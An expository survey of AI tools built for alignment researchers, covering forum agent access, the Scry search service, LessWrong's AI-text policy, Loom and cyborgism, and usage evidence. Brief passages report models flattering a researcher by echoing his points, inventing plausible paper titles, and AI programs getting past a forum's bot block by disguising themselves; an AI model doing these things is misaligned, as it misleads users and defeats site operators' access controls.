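Using a program to read LessWrong posts used to be awkward. In 2024, a user asked *Is there a way to get an article's raw or original content?* because they wanted to load posts on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding neural networks, into Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents. Ordinary text copied well, but formulas did not. A fraction lost its dividing line, which changed its meaning. Another user pointed to a page where programmers could query the site's database for the original text of any post.

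LessWrong now offers Markdown versions of most pages. An agent can request the latest posts, search the site, open a post, sort its comments by votes or date, and read everything filed under a tag or written by one user. The site's instructions for agents, which were still available in September 2026, include an address that forwards bug reports to the developers.

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which ran on the same code as LessWrong until recently, has put less work into this. Programs that copied its pages in bulk had long been slowing it down, so its developers opened a second site for bots, with the same content on separate servers (*Forum update*, 2023). The EA Forum still directs programs there. Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, again asked bots to use that site when announcing a rewrite of the forum's code, and noted that the forum had less than one full-time engineer.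 In July a reader reported that the bot site also seemed to block some AI programs, though these could easily get around the block by identifying themselves differently or by using GreaterWrong. The reader proposed making access as easy as possible for AI systems.

*EA Forum MCP Server* describes a free, volunteer-built program that lets assistants such as Claude search the EA Forum and retrieve its posts. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside data and programs. Its developer advises users to read the original posts as well.

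### What an agent gains by searching again

All this matters more for an agent than it would have for the chatbots, because an agent can read the results of its first search and decide what to look for next, while a chatbot like AlignmentSearch searches once per question.

Suppose a researcher asks whether anyone has answered the worry that, in a debate between AI systems, the dishonest side could win with an argument too complicated for the judge to check. An agent first searches using the researcher's words and finds a post that calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It then searches for that phrase, finds later work that uses it, opens the comments on the most relevant posts, and follows their links. A chatbot that searched only once, using the researcher's wording, could have missed the later work.

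If one search has a 40% chance of finding a particular relevant post, five independent searches have about a 92% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). The actual gain is smaller because searches on the same topic overlap, and if one misses a post, the next is more likely to miss it too. The gain is largest when an agent searches for a newly learned term or follows a link, because those steps differ most from the previous search.

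An agent can also fail in ways that a single search cannot. A poor early result can misdirect its later searches, and every page it opens uses some of its context window. It can still miss an existing answer to an objection, and a long search may make its report that nobody has answered the objection sound more certain than it should.

Scry, a service for such agents, began as alignment-explorer, a search tool for LessWrong and the EA Forum. ExoPriors, a small software company, released the tool, and its founder sought money on Manifund, a site for funding projects, to continue the work. *Show LW*, the LessWrong announcement of Scry, describes a database that also held arXiv papers, tweets and posts from Hacker News, a technology discussion site. Its maker built it in a couple of weeks with the help of coding models.

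A user pastes a prompt describing the database into Claude and asks a question in plain English. Claude writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and Scry runs it and returns the matching rows. The query can filter by exact properties, such as author or karma, and rank the remaining rows by embedding. A researcher could therefore ask for Paul Christiano's posts on interpretability and get only his, whereas AlignmentSearch's users had to hope that his name influenced a similarity score.

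Scry also lets an agent add and subtract embeddings. *Announcing Scry*, the EA Forum version of the announcement, gives the example of looking for posts about the collapse of FTX that mention guilt but do not sound guilty. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded many of the forum's causes. The agent makes one embedding for a guilty tone and another for guilt as a subject. Subtracting the subject embedding from the tone embedding leaves roughly the tone alone, and subtracting that from an embedding for the FTX crisis moves the search away from guilty-sounding posts. Users can also save a query, and Scry will rerun it regularly and email them when the results change.

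Agents still have to limit how much they read. In *Ask unprecedentedly*, its guide for agents, which is available in a third party's copy, ExoPriors tells them to request only 10 to 50 results at a time and to cut long texts to about 500 characters. That is fewer than 100 words, shorter than one of AlignmentSearch's blocks, so an agent has to open promising posts in full. An agent that must be sure it has every result should use a slower exhaustive search and go through the results page by page.

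An exhaustive search, unlike a similarity search, can show that no document in the database contains a certain phrase, though someone may still have made the same point in other words.

The first users found other limits. Someone asked how well the EA Forum represented the wider community, and the maker posted an answer from Scry, which included the figure that AI accounted for 99% of the forum's tagged posts when weighted by karma. Another user doubted this and checked the four most popular posts of all time. Two were about FTX, one about earning money to give away and one about health. The maker agreed that the data were sound and that Claude had analyzed them incorrectly. A figure computed from thousands of posts has no single passage that readers can check, as a chatbot's citation does, so they will notice a mistake only if the result looks strange or they rerun the query.

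In another test, a user asked Scry for the researchers whose work was closest to a particular essay, then invited the people it named to check the list. One replied that they had only shared a link to the paper Scry had counted as theirs. A third user found Scry useful for an academic topic but thought its coverage was too narrow, with little beyond arXiv and a few forums. Scry has since added far more of the internet and is now a more general search service than the alignment tool it began as.

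### Whose words they are

LessWrong introduced a new policy on model-written text with its 2026 editor. The old rule required authors who used AI help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, verify everything, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators said the style requirement amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

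The new policy allows model-written text if the author puts it in a marked block or a labelled section that readers can collapse.

| Counts as model output | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited | A person's text that uses facts or arguments found with a model's help |
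| Text that a model wrote and a person edited | Computer code |

LessWrong's automated detector now rejects a post if too much of its unmarked text looks like it was written by a language model. This applies to newcomers and most established users. LessWrong has not changed its separate rules on posts by AI agents.

The moderators based their justification on an earlier LessWrong essay, which argued that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words, and that a model's text has no thinking behind it. The moderators didn't think they needed the second claim, because it was enough that the named author hadn't produced the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a point, the author may have to admit that they didn't write the sentence and aren't that confident. Editing by a model can cause the same problem, because it adds qualifications and swaps words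 in ways that change the meaning, often without the author noticing.

Neel Nanda objected to the policy in the comments. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his writing, and edits the result until he is satisfied. As he read the policy, he would have had to mark several of his popular posts as model output. He would have broken the rule or published elsewhere instead, because he took a marked block as a sign that readers should ignore its contents. He preferred a label showing how much a model had contributed, or a statement that he stood by the post as if he had written it himself.

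A moderator replied that a label reading "50% AI written" would not tell readers which statements about the author's experience were true. The moderator also did not trust authors to judge whether they really stood behind a model's text, and had seen established users get this wrong, though less often than new ones. But the moderators considered Nanda's posts acceptable. They regarded tidying up dictation as different from the case they had in mind, and their detector scored his posts at zero. Nanda said he would be fairly happy with the policy if it covered text "written or dictated by a human".

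The exchange exposed a weakness in how LessWrong enforces the rule. The moderators care whether an author believes and understands a post's claims, but the detector responds to how the text reads. An author could pass by rewording a model's argument, or fail after using a model to tidy up a sincere one. One commenter cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts, and wanted authors to flag any they had not verified. Others pointed to a post on solar storms that LessWrong had recommended to its readers. Its author had used a model for research, which the policy would not have required them to label, and a physicist who read the post reportedly judged the plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator conceded that the post probably contained more errors than it should, but thought most complaints about the use of a model were misplaced.

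Another author had written two-thirds of a long series by dictating to Claude and feared having to mark all of it. The author later reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them basically useless, and began rewriting by hand, mostly blaming the dictation for not being detailed enough for complicated ideas. This is only one case, but it supports the moderators' suspicion that authors misjudge such text.

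Neither side was happy with the design of the blocks. LessWrong sets them in a slightly different typeface, with the model's name at the top and a small mark at the end. Several readers didn't notice the difference or thought that only the first paragraph belonged to the model, and people who follow the site through other programs may not see it. A moderator said the team had kept the blocks subtle so that authors would not avoid them. Raemon, another moderator, wanted them to look more like quotations so that readers would not mistake them for the author's own text. It is hard to meet both demands because a mark that everyone notices also lets people skip the text. One commenter liked the blocks because they would show whom to ignore, which was close to what Nanda feared.

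The EA Forum first relied on authors to disclose AI use honestly. According to the EA Forum (2026), some people disclosed AI use when they had used none, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have substantially edited it. In July 2026 its moderators began automatically labelling posts by their score on Pangram, a commercial detector they had found "remarkably accurate" when judging cases themselves. Authors no longer have to decide whether to disclose, but the label now depends entirely on how a text reads.

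Habryka had also planned a format that would avoid some of this dispute. An author would write an introduction of five to ten paragraphs and attach extensive background material, and readers would explore the idea by questioning a model with access to that material. The author could read the conversations and improve the material. Habryka thought model-written text was often decent when it answered a reader's own question and terrible when someone else had prompted it. He hoped to release the format within a month, but LessWrong doesn't appear to have done so. Neither the March 2026 announcement nor the site's September 2026 instructions for agents includes it. Readers can give a post to their own assistant and ask it questions, but the author won't see the conversation.

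## Models and writing interfaces meant to think along with researchers

LessWrong's features help with a draft or question that someone already has. Several alignment researchers wanted help earlier, while an idea was still forming, and hoped to get it from models trained on the field's writing or from interfaces that let a person steer a model's text as it is generated.

### Asking for an author and a score

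By the spring of 2022, the team behind the Alignment Research Dataset (ARD) had begun fine-tuning models on its collection. The team planned to start each training text with a short header giving the author's username and the post's karma. Fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each word from the words before it, so a model trained on thousands of these texts learns what posts with a given author and score are usually like. A user can then type a header with any name and number, and the model writes a post to match. The team thought that some usernames might work better than others for particular tasks, and considered adding headers to arXiv papers too. Prompting with a researcher's username would have been an easy way to build what the survey's respondents wanted most, an AI version of a favourite researcher.

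Karma is an awkward stand-in for quality, though. If a model has learned the patterns perfectly, the posts it writes follow this rule:

P(text | author, karma) = P(text | author) × P(karma | text, author) / P(karma | author)

The first factor on the right describes what the author usually writes. The second gives more weight to posts that readers would probably have given that score, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of an author's posts are technical notes, 2% of which reach 200 karma, and the other 10% are essays for a wide audience, 30% of which do. A request for a 200-karma post by this author then returns an essay about 63% of the time (0.030 / (0.030 + 0.018)), so someone who wanted a better technical note will mostly get a different kind of post.

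A model can also pick up a researcher's vocabulary and habits without being able to infer what that researcher would conclude about a new problem. The ARD team publicly demonstrated only its GPT-J summariser.

### Why the builders kept their tools private

Capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, also consists largely of reading papers, writing code and drafting. The ARD team accepted that its tools could speed up this work, especially if the team sold them or gave them to everyone. It therefore planned to share them only with alignment researchers and to keep private any dataset that wasn't specific to alignment.

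The caution extended to news that a method had worked. When OpenAI released a model that could insert text into the middle of a passage, it didn't explain the method. People who worked with the team soon found a way to do the same, helped by knowing it was possible.

The team largely agreed with the objection that companies would build such tools anyway, and build them better, and named Elicit and several commercial writing products as examples. It still expected to be useful because it would know how alignment researchers worked and could quickly connect each new model to their tools.

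A simple model shows what the secrecy was meant to protect. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, C, at a rate c per year, while alignment researchers work at a rate a. A new tool multiplies the speed of alignment researchers by s₁ and that of capabilities researchers by s₂. The alignment work finished in time is then

W = (a × s₁) × C / (c × s₂)

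so the tool multiplies it by s₁/s₂. A private tool that makes alignment researchers 30% faster adds 30%. If both groups get the tool and gain equally, the amount of alignment work doesn't change, though governments and everyone else have fewer years to prepare. And if the tool speeds up capabilities research by 30% and alignment research by only 5%, it cuts the finished alignment work by 19%. The model ignores alignment work that can only begin once advanced systems exist, but it explains why the team cared less about how good its tools were than about who gained more from them.

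The team believed that its best feedback might come from demonstrating tools to many different users, but because the project was private, it could do this only on a small scale. The privacy also means that outsiders cannot tell how well the tools worked.

### Loom

Loom is an interface for a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text and that its maker has not yet turned into an assistant. If a user types a question, a base model may write an answer, but it may also write another question or the rest of an exam paper, since any of these could plausibly come next. The pseudonymous writer janus developed Loom for GPT-3, partly while writing fiction with it. A session goes roughly like this:

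1. The user writes an opening, which can be a phrase or several pages, and sets how many continuations to generate and how long they should be.
2. The model writes that many, all from the same starting point. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's writings, calls them "multiverse branches".
3. The user reads the branches, picks one, and edits it if necessary.
4. The user asks for new branches from there, or goes back to any earlier point and tries another direction.

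Loom saves every branch in a tree, so the user loses nothing by abandoning one. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a later remake for the note-taking program Obsidian, in which the user requests new branches from the cursor with a single keyboard shortcut. The remake displays the tree in a sidebar, along with the full text of the current passage and its alternatives.

Branching helps because a base model continues its own text, so one silly sentence makes others more likely. Suppose that 30% of its 50-word continuations are good enough to keep, and that a passage needs ten in a row. Without branching, the model succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts (0.3¹⁰). If it writes five continuations at each step, the chance that at least one is good is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and a user who finds none can ask for five more. On average, the user reads about 3,000 words to get a 500-word passage.

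All of this depends on the user recognising the good branch. That is fairly easy in a story, where a reader can tell at once which sentence is better. It is harder in an argument about whether training could produce a deceptive model, because the branch that reads best may be wrong, and the user may then build later steps on its mistake.

### The case for human-led use

In 2023, janus and Nicholas Kees turned this way of working into a research programme, which they called cyborgism. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction Kees wrote with two others, places cyborgism within a group of projects that grew out of janus's idea of language models as simulators. On this view, a base model has no goals of its own but can imitate many kinds of character, including ones with goals.

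The argument for cyborgism starts with the weaknesses of GPT models at the time. The models didn't pursue goals reliably, lost track of long texts, drifted from the facts, and behaved very differently from one attempt to the next. Building an automated research assistant requires fixing these faults. But janus and Kees thought the same faults kept the models from being autonomous agents, so fixing them would bring dangerous AI closer. They also expected automated assistants to become really useful only shortly before they became dangerous, which would leave little time to benefit from them.

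They proposed using the models' faults instead of correcting them. A model whose output varies widely is a poor source of facts, but it suits someone who wants fifty ideas and will keep only the best. A model with no memory of the past month's work gives answers that aren't influenced by it, as its user's are. It will also reason from premises that nobody believes. The researcher supplies the goals and the judgement. In practice, the programme meant building more interfaces like Loom and training alignment researchers to use them until they could predict how a model would continue a text.

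janus and Kees described several ways in which this could go wrong. The evidence that it helped was mostly anecdotal, including janus's own account of working with GPT-3. There would also be constant pressure to hand over a little more control. They compared it to a missile, which a designer can make more accurate with a better shape or better sights, but only up to a point, after which the easiest improvement is to let the missile steer itself. And the same tools would help capabilities researchers. janus and Kees suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without practice, and restricting access if that wasn't enough.

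Readers questioned whether the person really stays in charge. One, who largely supported the idea, noted that the model also steers, because it determines where the text goes within each branch. Branch choices account for little of the text's information. Choosing one of five branches conveys about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), so ten choices convey about 23 bits, while a 500-word English passage contains about 2,500 bits at the usual estimate of about one bit per letter. Users also add their own sentences and edits, but the model supplies most of the passage for them to accept or reject. Another reader expected the person to remain the slow part of the process and would have been very surprised if research sped up by even 50%.

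A reader who tried Loom found it fun but sometimes frustrating. janus answered that the public version was old and hard to use, and that the newer ones were proprietary or not open to the public. Base models were also becoming harder to get. A commenter on *The Compleat Cybornaut* noted that OpenAI was offering the GPT-4 base model only to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the effects of AI, and wondered whether the company would restrict tools like Loom, which use far more computing than a chat.

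AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, a programme that matches new alignment researchers with mentors, both hosted work on cyborgism in 2023. LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page includes a post on Pantheon, a later interface by Kees and Sofia Vanhanen.

### Data on research in progress

The ARD contains only finished writing. In January 2023, a Google engineer proposed on the EA Forum collecting data on the research process as well. As far as the engineer knew, nobody in any science was recording their own work to train a model. The engineer argued that if alignment researchers started early, they would have an advantage over capabilities researchers once models could use the data.

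| Recording | What a model could learn from it | Burden on the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Version history of a shared document | To predict the author's next deletion or insertion | Almost none, and old documents count |
| Emails and chat messages | How researchers discuss their work | Little change to how they work |
| Screen and keystrokes | How to use a computer for research | Intrusive |
| Meetings | To ask questions and give feedback | Everyone present must agree |
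| Spoken commentary while working | The reason for each step | 10–20% more time, by Neel Nanda's estimate |

The engineer also recognized that a leak could expose private conversations or research that someone had withheld for safety reasons, and that newcomers might avoid a field whose members seemed to be under constant surveillance. Participation would have to be voluntary, with each researcher free to store their own recordings.

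Jacques Thibodeau, who had helped build the ARD and run the survey, replied that his group had discussed such data for about a year but had done nothing serious beyond the text dataset. He expected to work full-time on tools of this kind from February to the end of April 2023. He thought people would contribute recordings only if it took almost no effort. A year later, one LessWrong commenter was assembling such a record alone, with code, mathematics, diagrams, and questions and answers. The commenter was also considering taking a voice recorder on walks with friends to capture explanations. The commenter hoped that others would assemble similar records.

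In the spring of 2022, Ought, the nonprofit that created Elicit, ran the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered $200 to $2,000 for each useful alignment research task described precisely enough for a machine to attempt. Each submission had to describe the user and the situation, specify the input and output types, and include 2 to 20 worked examples. Contributors could also list documents that the model must not see.

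In one of Ought's examples, a researcher asks why a paper on training a summariser penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The reason is that the program scoring the summaries was trained on text close to that behaviour and would misjudge anything very different. Another example is a request for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about events that people can't see. Ought excluded the results of an earlier prize on the same problem from this task, so that a model couldn't copy them.

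Ought wanted the tasks partly to settle a dispute. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, another prominent alignment researcher, thought early AI systems could contribute a great deal to alignment research. Yudkowsky thought any system able to do so would already be dangerous, because of the ability the work requires. Ought suspected the two sides might have different tasks in mind. It also warned that a failure on these tasks would be weak evidence, since in practice a program would divide them into smaller steps.

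About two dozen task ideas came in. One was to list only those ideas in a new paper that the researcher's notes didn't already contain. Another was to search old alignment writing for hidden mistakes, on the grounds that a single real find would justify reading thousands of false alarms. Reading 3,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take 100 hours per find, which could still be worthwhile if the reader recognises the real mistake.

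Good examples were hard to write. Someone who proposed a tool for listing the concepts a reader needs before starting a paper found the answers much harder to write than expected and was unhappy with the results. Another task had examples about the welfare of egg-laying hens, and a third had examples about the causes of obesity. Ought replied to both that it would prefer examples from alignment. One person asked for a system that would predict why Yudkowsky thinks an approach is doomed, but left it to somebody else to find the examples and collect the bounty.

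The offer closed on 31 May 2022. The organisers said they would review the submissions over the next week, write to the winners and publish a summary. Ought's announcement does not link to one, so it is unclear how many tasks won or whether they influenced Elicit.

### Useful for code, useless for philosophy

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, works on what he calls mathematical philosophy, which turns vague ideas about reasoning and agency into axioms. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), he compared how well models helped him with this work and with programming. In programming they made mistakes, but he could point these out until the code worked, and in an unfamiliar language this was sometimes faster than writing it himself. On alignment he got "garbage", because the models enthusiastically agreed with him and repeated his points back, and when they attempted an argument, it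 was usually wrong.

He had run no systematic tests, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude before Claude 3. Claude 3 seemed somewhat better to him, but he supposed its programming had improved as well. His verdict is one expert's impression of models now several generations old.

Demski weighed several explanations for the difference. Some people told him that if models could do alignment theory, everyone would already be dead, but he thought the same people would have said this about programming a few years earlier. Others pointed out that models have seen much less mathematical philosophy than code, which he considered plausible but unproven. The subject might also be harder. He accepted this only in part, because both activities translate ordinary language into a formal one, and he wanted to know exactly what made one harder.

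In a footnote he suggested that models may have helped him more with programming because he was worse at it than at alignment research, since models help beginners more than experts. That would explain much of the contrast without any difference between the subjects, and would mean that newcomers to alignment were already getting more from models than he was. Another explanation is that he could run the code and base his complaints on what was still wrong.

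Demski worried that if models speed up programming much more than alignment theory, releasing them publicly favours capabilities research. The ARD team had kept its tools private to try to avoid the same imbalance. Demski concluded that developers should make it a safety priority for their models, including those they sell to the public, to help safety research more than capabilities research.

The essay then criticises how companies build assistants. Demski's brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and got a long list of generic advice. He had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished explaining it, so a question would have been more useful. Demski compared such assistants to a nervous intern who runs off to write a report at the slightest hint. He thought developers favoured push-button systems because they are easier to train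 and to imagine, and appeal to the managers who control budgets. He preferred systems that increase what their users can do, as a wiki does.

He also objected to OpenAI's goal of building an automated alignment researcher, because a group whose main approach to alignment is to speed up alignment work with AI may never settle what that work is. He therefore proposed that engineers who build with language models pair up with safety researchers who already have research to speed up. The engineers would make tools, and the researchers would test them and give feedback. A pair could be two people or two organisations, and the result might be a shared assistant that many researchers help to train, somewhat like a wiki.

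The proposal depends on better ways of correcting a model. When Demski asked for papers on a niche topic, Claude and GPT-4 usually made up plausible ones. He considered this fairly good performance from a system that has learned what people tend to write, and thought that the remedy was to give it the specific facts it lacked. A thumbs-down button can't do that. He sketched an alternative:

1. The user highlights the faulty part of an answer.
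2. The model suggests corrections, and the user picks one or writes another.
3. The model drafts amendments to its constitution, a written list of principles that guides its behaviour, so that it will catch this kind of fault in future. The user again picks or writes one.
4. The system generates examples of how the model would behave with the amendment.
5. The user revises the amendment until the examples look right, and then accepts it.

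Demski wanted the preview because small changes to a model can spread in unexpected ways. Anthropic had trained Claude with a method called Constitutional AI, and whenever Demski discussed alignment, Claude proposed the method as the solution, often incoherently. He believed Anthropic had only meant Claude to know some facts about itself. A commenter thought the training method directly taught Claude to love its constitution, and Demski replied that the enthusiasm was still unintended.

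A preview is more likely to show common side effects than rare ones. If an amendment has a bad effect in 5% of conversations, 20 examples will include at least one bad case 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the effect occurs in 1% of conversations, 20 examples will include one only 18% of the time.

Demski left open whether corrections should change the model's instructions or the model itself. Individuals could fine-tune a small model of around 8 billion parameters, but he had heard from a private source that new knowledge spreads well only in models above roughly 40 billion, which he thought individuals couldn't afford to train. Gwern argues in *Guardian Angel* that instructions alone aren't enough for his proposal, a personal model that learns to produce its user's kind of work at a higher standard. It is meant for people in general, not just alignment researchers, but it relies on the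 same kind of patient correction by one user.

Several commenters thought Demski should first change how he used the models. He explained that he typically wrote many pages about whatever interested him, pressed enter now and then, and skimmed or ignored the replies. One commenter had never succeeded with long conversations but got good results by asking one question and rephrasing it several times. Another suggested pasting an alignment paper into a base model to see how it would continue, which is close to what Loom's users do. Someone had already tried this with the opening of a paper they wanted to read, and the continuation was too poor to be interesting.

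A commenter also suspected that Demski's plan amounted to building generally useful AI and letting the good side use it first. Demski answered that training on feedback from safety researchers would mainly make the AI better at helping with safety research, and that the project should keep checking that it did. He conceded that the correction tools could serve any field, and that teaching models to work with proof-checking software was more worrying.

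### Thibodeau's research assistant

Thibodeau began planning an assistant for alignment researchers before Demski's essay. In 2023 he summarised a funding application on the EA Forum, where he posts as jacquesthibs. He asked for a year's salary and, if possible, money for engineers. The system would use several language models for different parts of the research process. He hoped it would eventually make alignment research 10 to 100 times more productive in the last year before dangerously capable AI.

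This is a very demanding target. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When Ought announced its prize, it supposed that alignment might be 70% easy work that machines could do and 30% hard work that they couldn't. Even if the easy part took no time, research would go only 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speedup requires the tool to take over at least 90% of the work, and a hundredfold speedup requires at least 99%. The survey respondent who spent a fifth of their time staring into space until ideas surfaced could work at most five times faster, unless the tool also generated ideas. Thibodeau thought the choice of project could make the difference between no value and a hundredfold increase, and wanted the assistant to help with that choice besides speeding up research.

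By the summer of 2024, Thibodeau was spending more time on the assistant and recruiting contributors. He kept it private, as the ARD team had done with its tools. He planned to build separate features that would later work together, many of them inside VS Code, a popular code editor. A model would periodically look through the researcher's project and show suggestions in a side window. Thibodeau worried that too many suggestions would break the researcher's concentration, and considered showing them only after a work session. He also wanted a library of ready-made code, including code for training on several processors at once, which programmers in the 2022 survey had struggled with. Outside VS Code, he planned a personalised newsletter on new research and a program that would suggest relevant papers to people who posted project proposals.

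Most of these features would help applied researchers more than conceptual ones. If Demski's experience was typical, they suited what models did well at the time, but they largely did not address his own difficulty. Thibodeau came closer to Demski's difficulty in a list of problems for outside developers, where he asked how a tool could connect the field's open questions with criticisms of them so that researchers could choose better directions.

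He wrote that list for a hackathon that he helped organise with Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety research events. The hackathon ran online and in person from 26 to 28 July 2024, offered $2,000 in prizes, and was open to people without advanced knowledge of AI. The problems included finding the few useful points in papers that researchers have no time to read, and turning a one-day experiment into a full study with several models and datasets. He also wanted to help researchers who used language models less than they would like because writing a good prompt took too long. Meanwhile, Thibodeau was inviting alignment and governance researchers to a private Discord server to test the assistant. He expected to know within two or three months whether it was useful enough to justify asking for more money.

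## Who used these aids, and for what

Thibodeau doesn't seem to have published what his testers thought of the research assistant. Information about users is also missing for most of the other aids, because only the builders could count users and few reported a count. The available evidence is a handful of measured figures, some statements by builders, and remarks from individual users. Each kind of evidence has its own bias. Builders tend to remember their most impressive users, and people who post remarks are often unusually keen or annoyed.

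### The dataset

In his 2024 call for contributors, Jacques Thibodeau wrote that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used the ARD, that Anthropic had used it for evaluations "as far as I know", and that it supplied data to Stampy, the chatbot on AISafety.info. Outsiders can easily confirm only the claim about Stampy, since the volunteers describe the same arrangement. Thibodeau mentions only one person at OpenAI and doesn't say what that person did with the data.

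At one point the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* page showed a single download in the previous month, while a listing on Hugging Face showed 1.79k beside the date of the last update, 16 November 2023. The second number is unlabeled but is probably a download count too. Both could be right for different months, because a program that downloads the data again each time it runs can produce hundreds of downloads for one user. Nine people had liked the dataset. Although the data were out of date, nobody had started a thread in the discussion section of StampyAI's page, where users can report errors.

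Published research that uses the ARD is hard to find. The clearest case is Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms, which reused at least one of the dataset's Arbital pages. There may be others that automatic indexes miss, because the citation that the volunteers ask users to copy has the wrong identifier for the paper by Kirchner and colleagues and misspells a co-author's name.

Some studies that needed AI safety writing took it from sources other than the ARD. *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how writing about AI in training data affects a model's behaviour, tested models on 4,174 questions that Claude wrote from well-known safety texts: a forecasting scenario called AI 2027, the blogs of Anthropic and Redwood Research, Carlsmith's essays, two podcasts and a textbook. At least the scenario and the textbook came out after the last update to the ARD's public copy.

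### Mapping the field again

People surveying alignment research are the most likely users of a collection of the field's literature. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, from the consultancy Arb Research, is the third in a yearly series that lists who is working on what. It sorts about 800 links into about 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023.

According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the team collected about 300 links by hand, then wrote programs to gather the rest. The programs collected arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts filed under AI, and several people's lists of links. A language model then discarded irrelevant links and assigned the others to agendas. The model systematically left out some relevant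 work, so the team loosened the filter, went through everything that passed, and reclassified it by hand. The team also tried having a model revise the list of agendas to fit the papers, and tried automatic clustering, the method Kirchner and colleagues had used in 2022, but neither worked well.

To find criticisms of each agenda, the team used LessWrong's list of posts that link to a given post, Google Scholar's list of citing papers, and manual searches. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. The methodology does not mention the ARD, the chatbots or Elicit. The ARD's public copy would not have helped, since the review covers the year to 30 November 2025.

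The review also contained errors typical of language models. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work it listed, pointed out that three entries had correct links but nonexistent titles, and that the link for one listed criticism led to a placeholder address. The team said it had written the review itself and had used models only for specific tasks. One was extracting details such as titles from the links, which may have produced the false titles.

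Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 AI ethics papers. For the safety papers, they combined their own earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with manually retrieved work by 35 labs and individual researchers. They had GPT-6 Luna, a general OpenAI model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field. They seem to cite Kirchner and colleagues only for the point that new safety research often appears outside peer review.

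Corm also built the database of safety papers from scratch, and used the ARD's code only to add forum posts. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, Corm reports using the database to find datasets for another project, which aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party bias from the model Kimi K2.5. A commenter who was considering a similar database, mainly of LessWrong posts, wanted to reuse the list of papers. Corm's account is an anecdote about using one's own tool, but it at least names a project that the tool helped.

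### Visitors to the chatbots

AISafety.info records visits but doesn't seem to have published totals for the site or the bot. The best evidence is still *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, the contributor's notes on visits in the summer of 2024. Some visitors were mainly curious about the bot itself. One asked whether Anthropic worked with the Stampy team, and the bot replied that it didn't know.

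The notes contain no totals, but they link to recordings by serial number. The numbers rose from 2,012 on the evening of 25 June to 3,907 on the evening of 14 July, or about 100 a day. If each recorded page view gets its own number, the project recorded about 100 page views a day across all the pages it tracked, and the bot accounted for only some of them. This is only a rough estimate of scale, because the software may have recorded only a sample of visits.

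None of the visitors was recognisably an alignment researcher, but researchers may have used the bot's private version without appearing in these recordings. The only outside account of anyone using AlignmentSearch seems to be the LessWrong user's short test.

### Elicit and the forum features

In 2022, Ought estimated that about 8% of Elicit's users belonged to the rationality and effective altruism communities. Conceptual alignment researchers were probably a smaller share, because many people in those communities do no alignment research. But even a small share of Elicit's users could include most alignment researchers. For example, if Elicit had 20,000 users and there were 300 alignment researchers (both numbers are invented), all 300 could use it and make up only 1.5% of its users.

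The company later said that researchers at OpenAI, among other places, used Elicit, but these could be researchers of any kind. The firmest evidence is the three Center for Security and Emerging Technology publications that cite Elicit, because anyone can look them up. They show that AI policy researchers used it, but provide little evidence about alignment researchers.

Testers of LessWrong's 2024 chat window described how they planned to use it, which is weaker evidence than a record of actual use. The most useful figure for JargonBot would be the share of suggested terms that authors approved, but *JargonBot Beta Test* could not include it because it is the launch announcement. JargonBot's developer already worried that authors would approve too few terms for readers of intermediate experience, and asked authors whether approving terms felt like a chore.

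LessWrong could probably use its own database to calculate the approval rate and count the posts that use the model-written blocks introduced in 2026. That count would show how many authors are willing to label such text, but not how many use a model. Neel Nanda, for instance, drafted posts with Gemini but objected to the label.

### What researchers use in 2026

No survey since 2022 seems to have asked alignment researchers which AI tools they use. The closest is by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and April, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics or PhD students. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On average, respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months, but agents for only seven.

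METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and it paid about 70% of participants. Such a sample can easily exaggerate how common a tool is. If Claude Code users were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of one third would appear as one half.

The survey measured speed and value separately. A researcher who builds an interactive data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster, but the project may hardly benefit. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians for the three questions on value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, whose work on dangerous capabilities is close to alignment research, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful because they knew of METR's 2025 experiment,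 in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. They may also do different kinds of work. METR leaned weakly towards thinking that its staff's estimates were closer to the truth.

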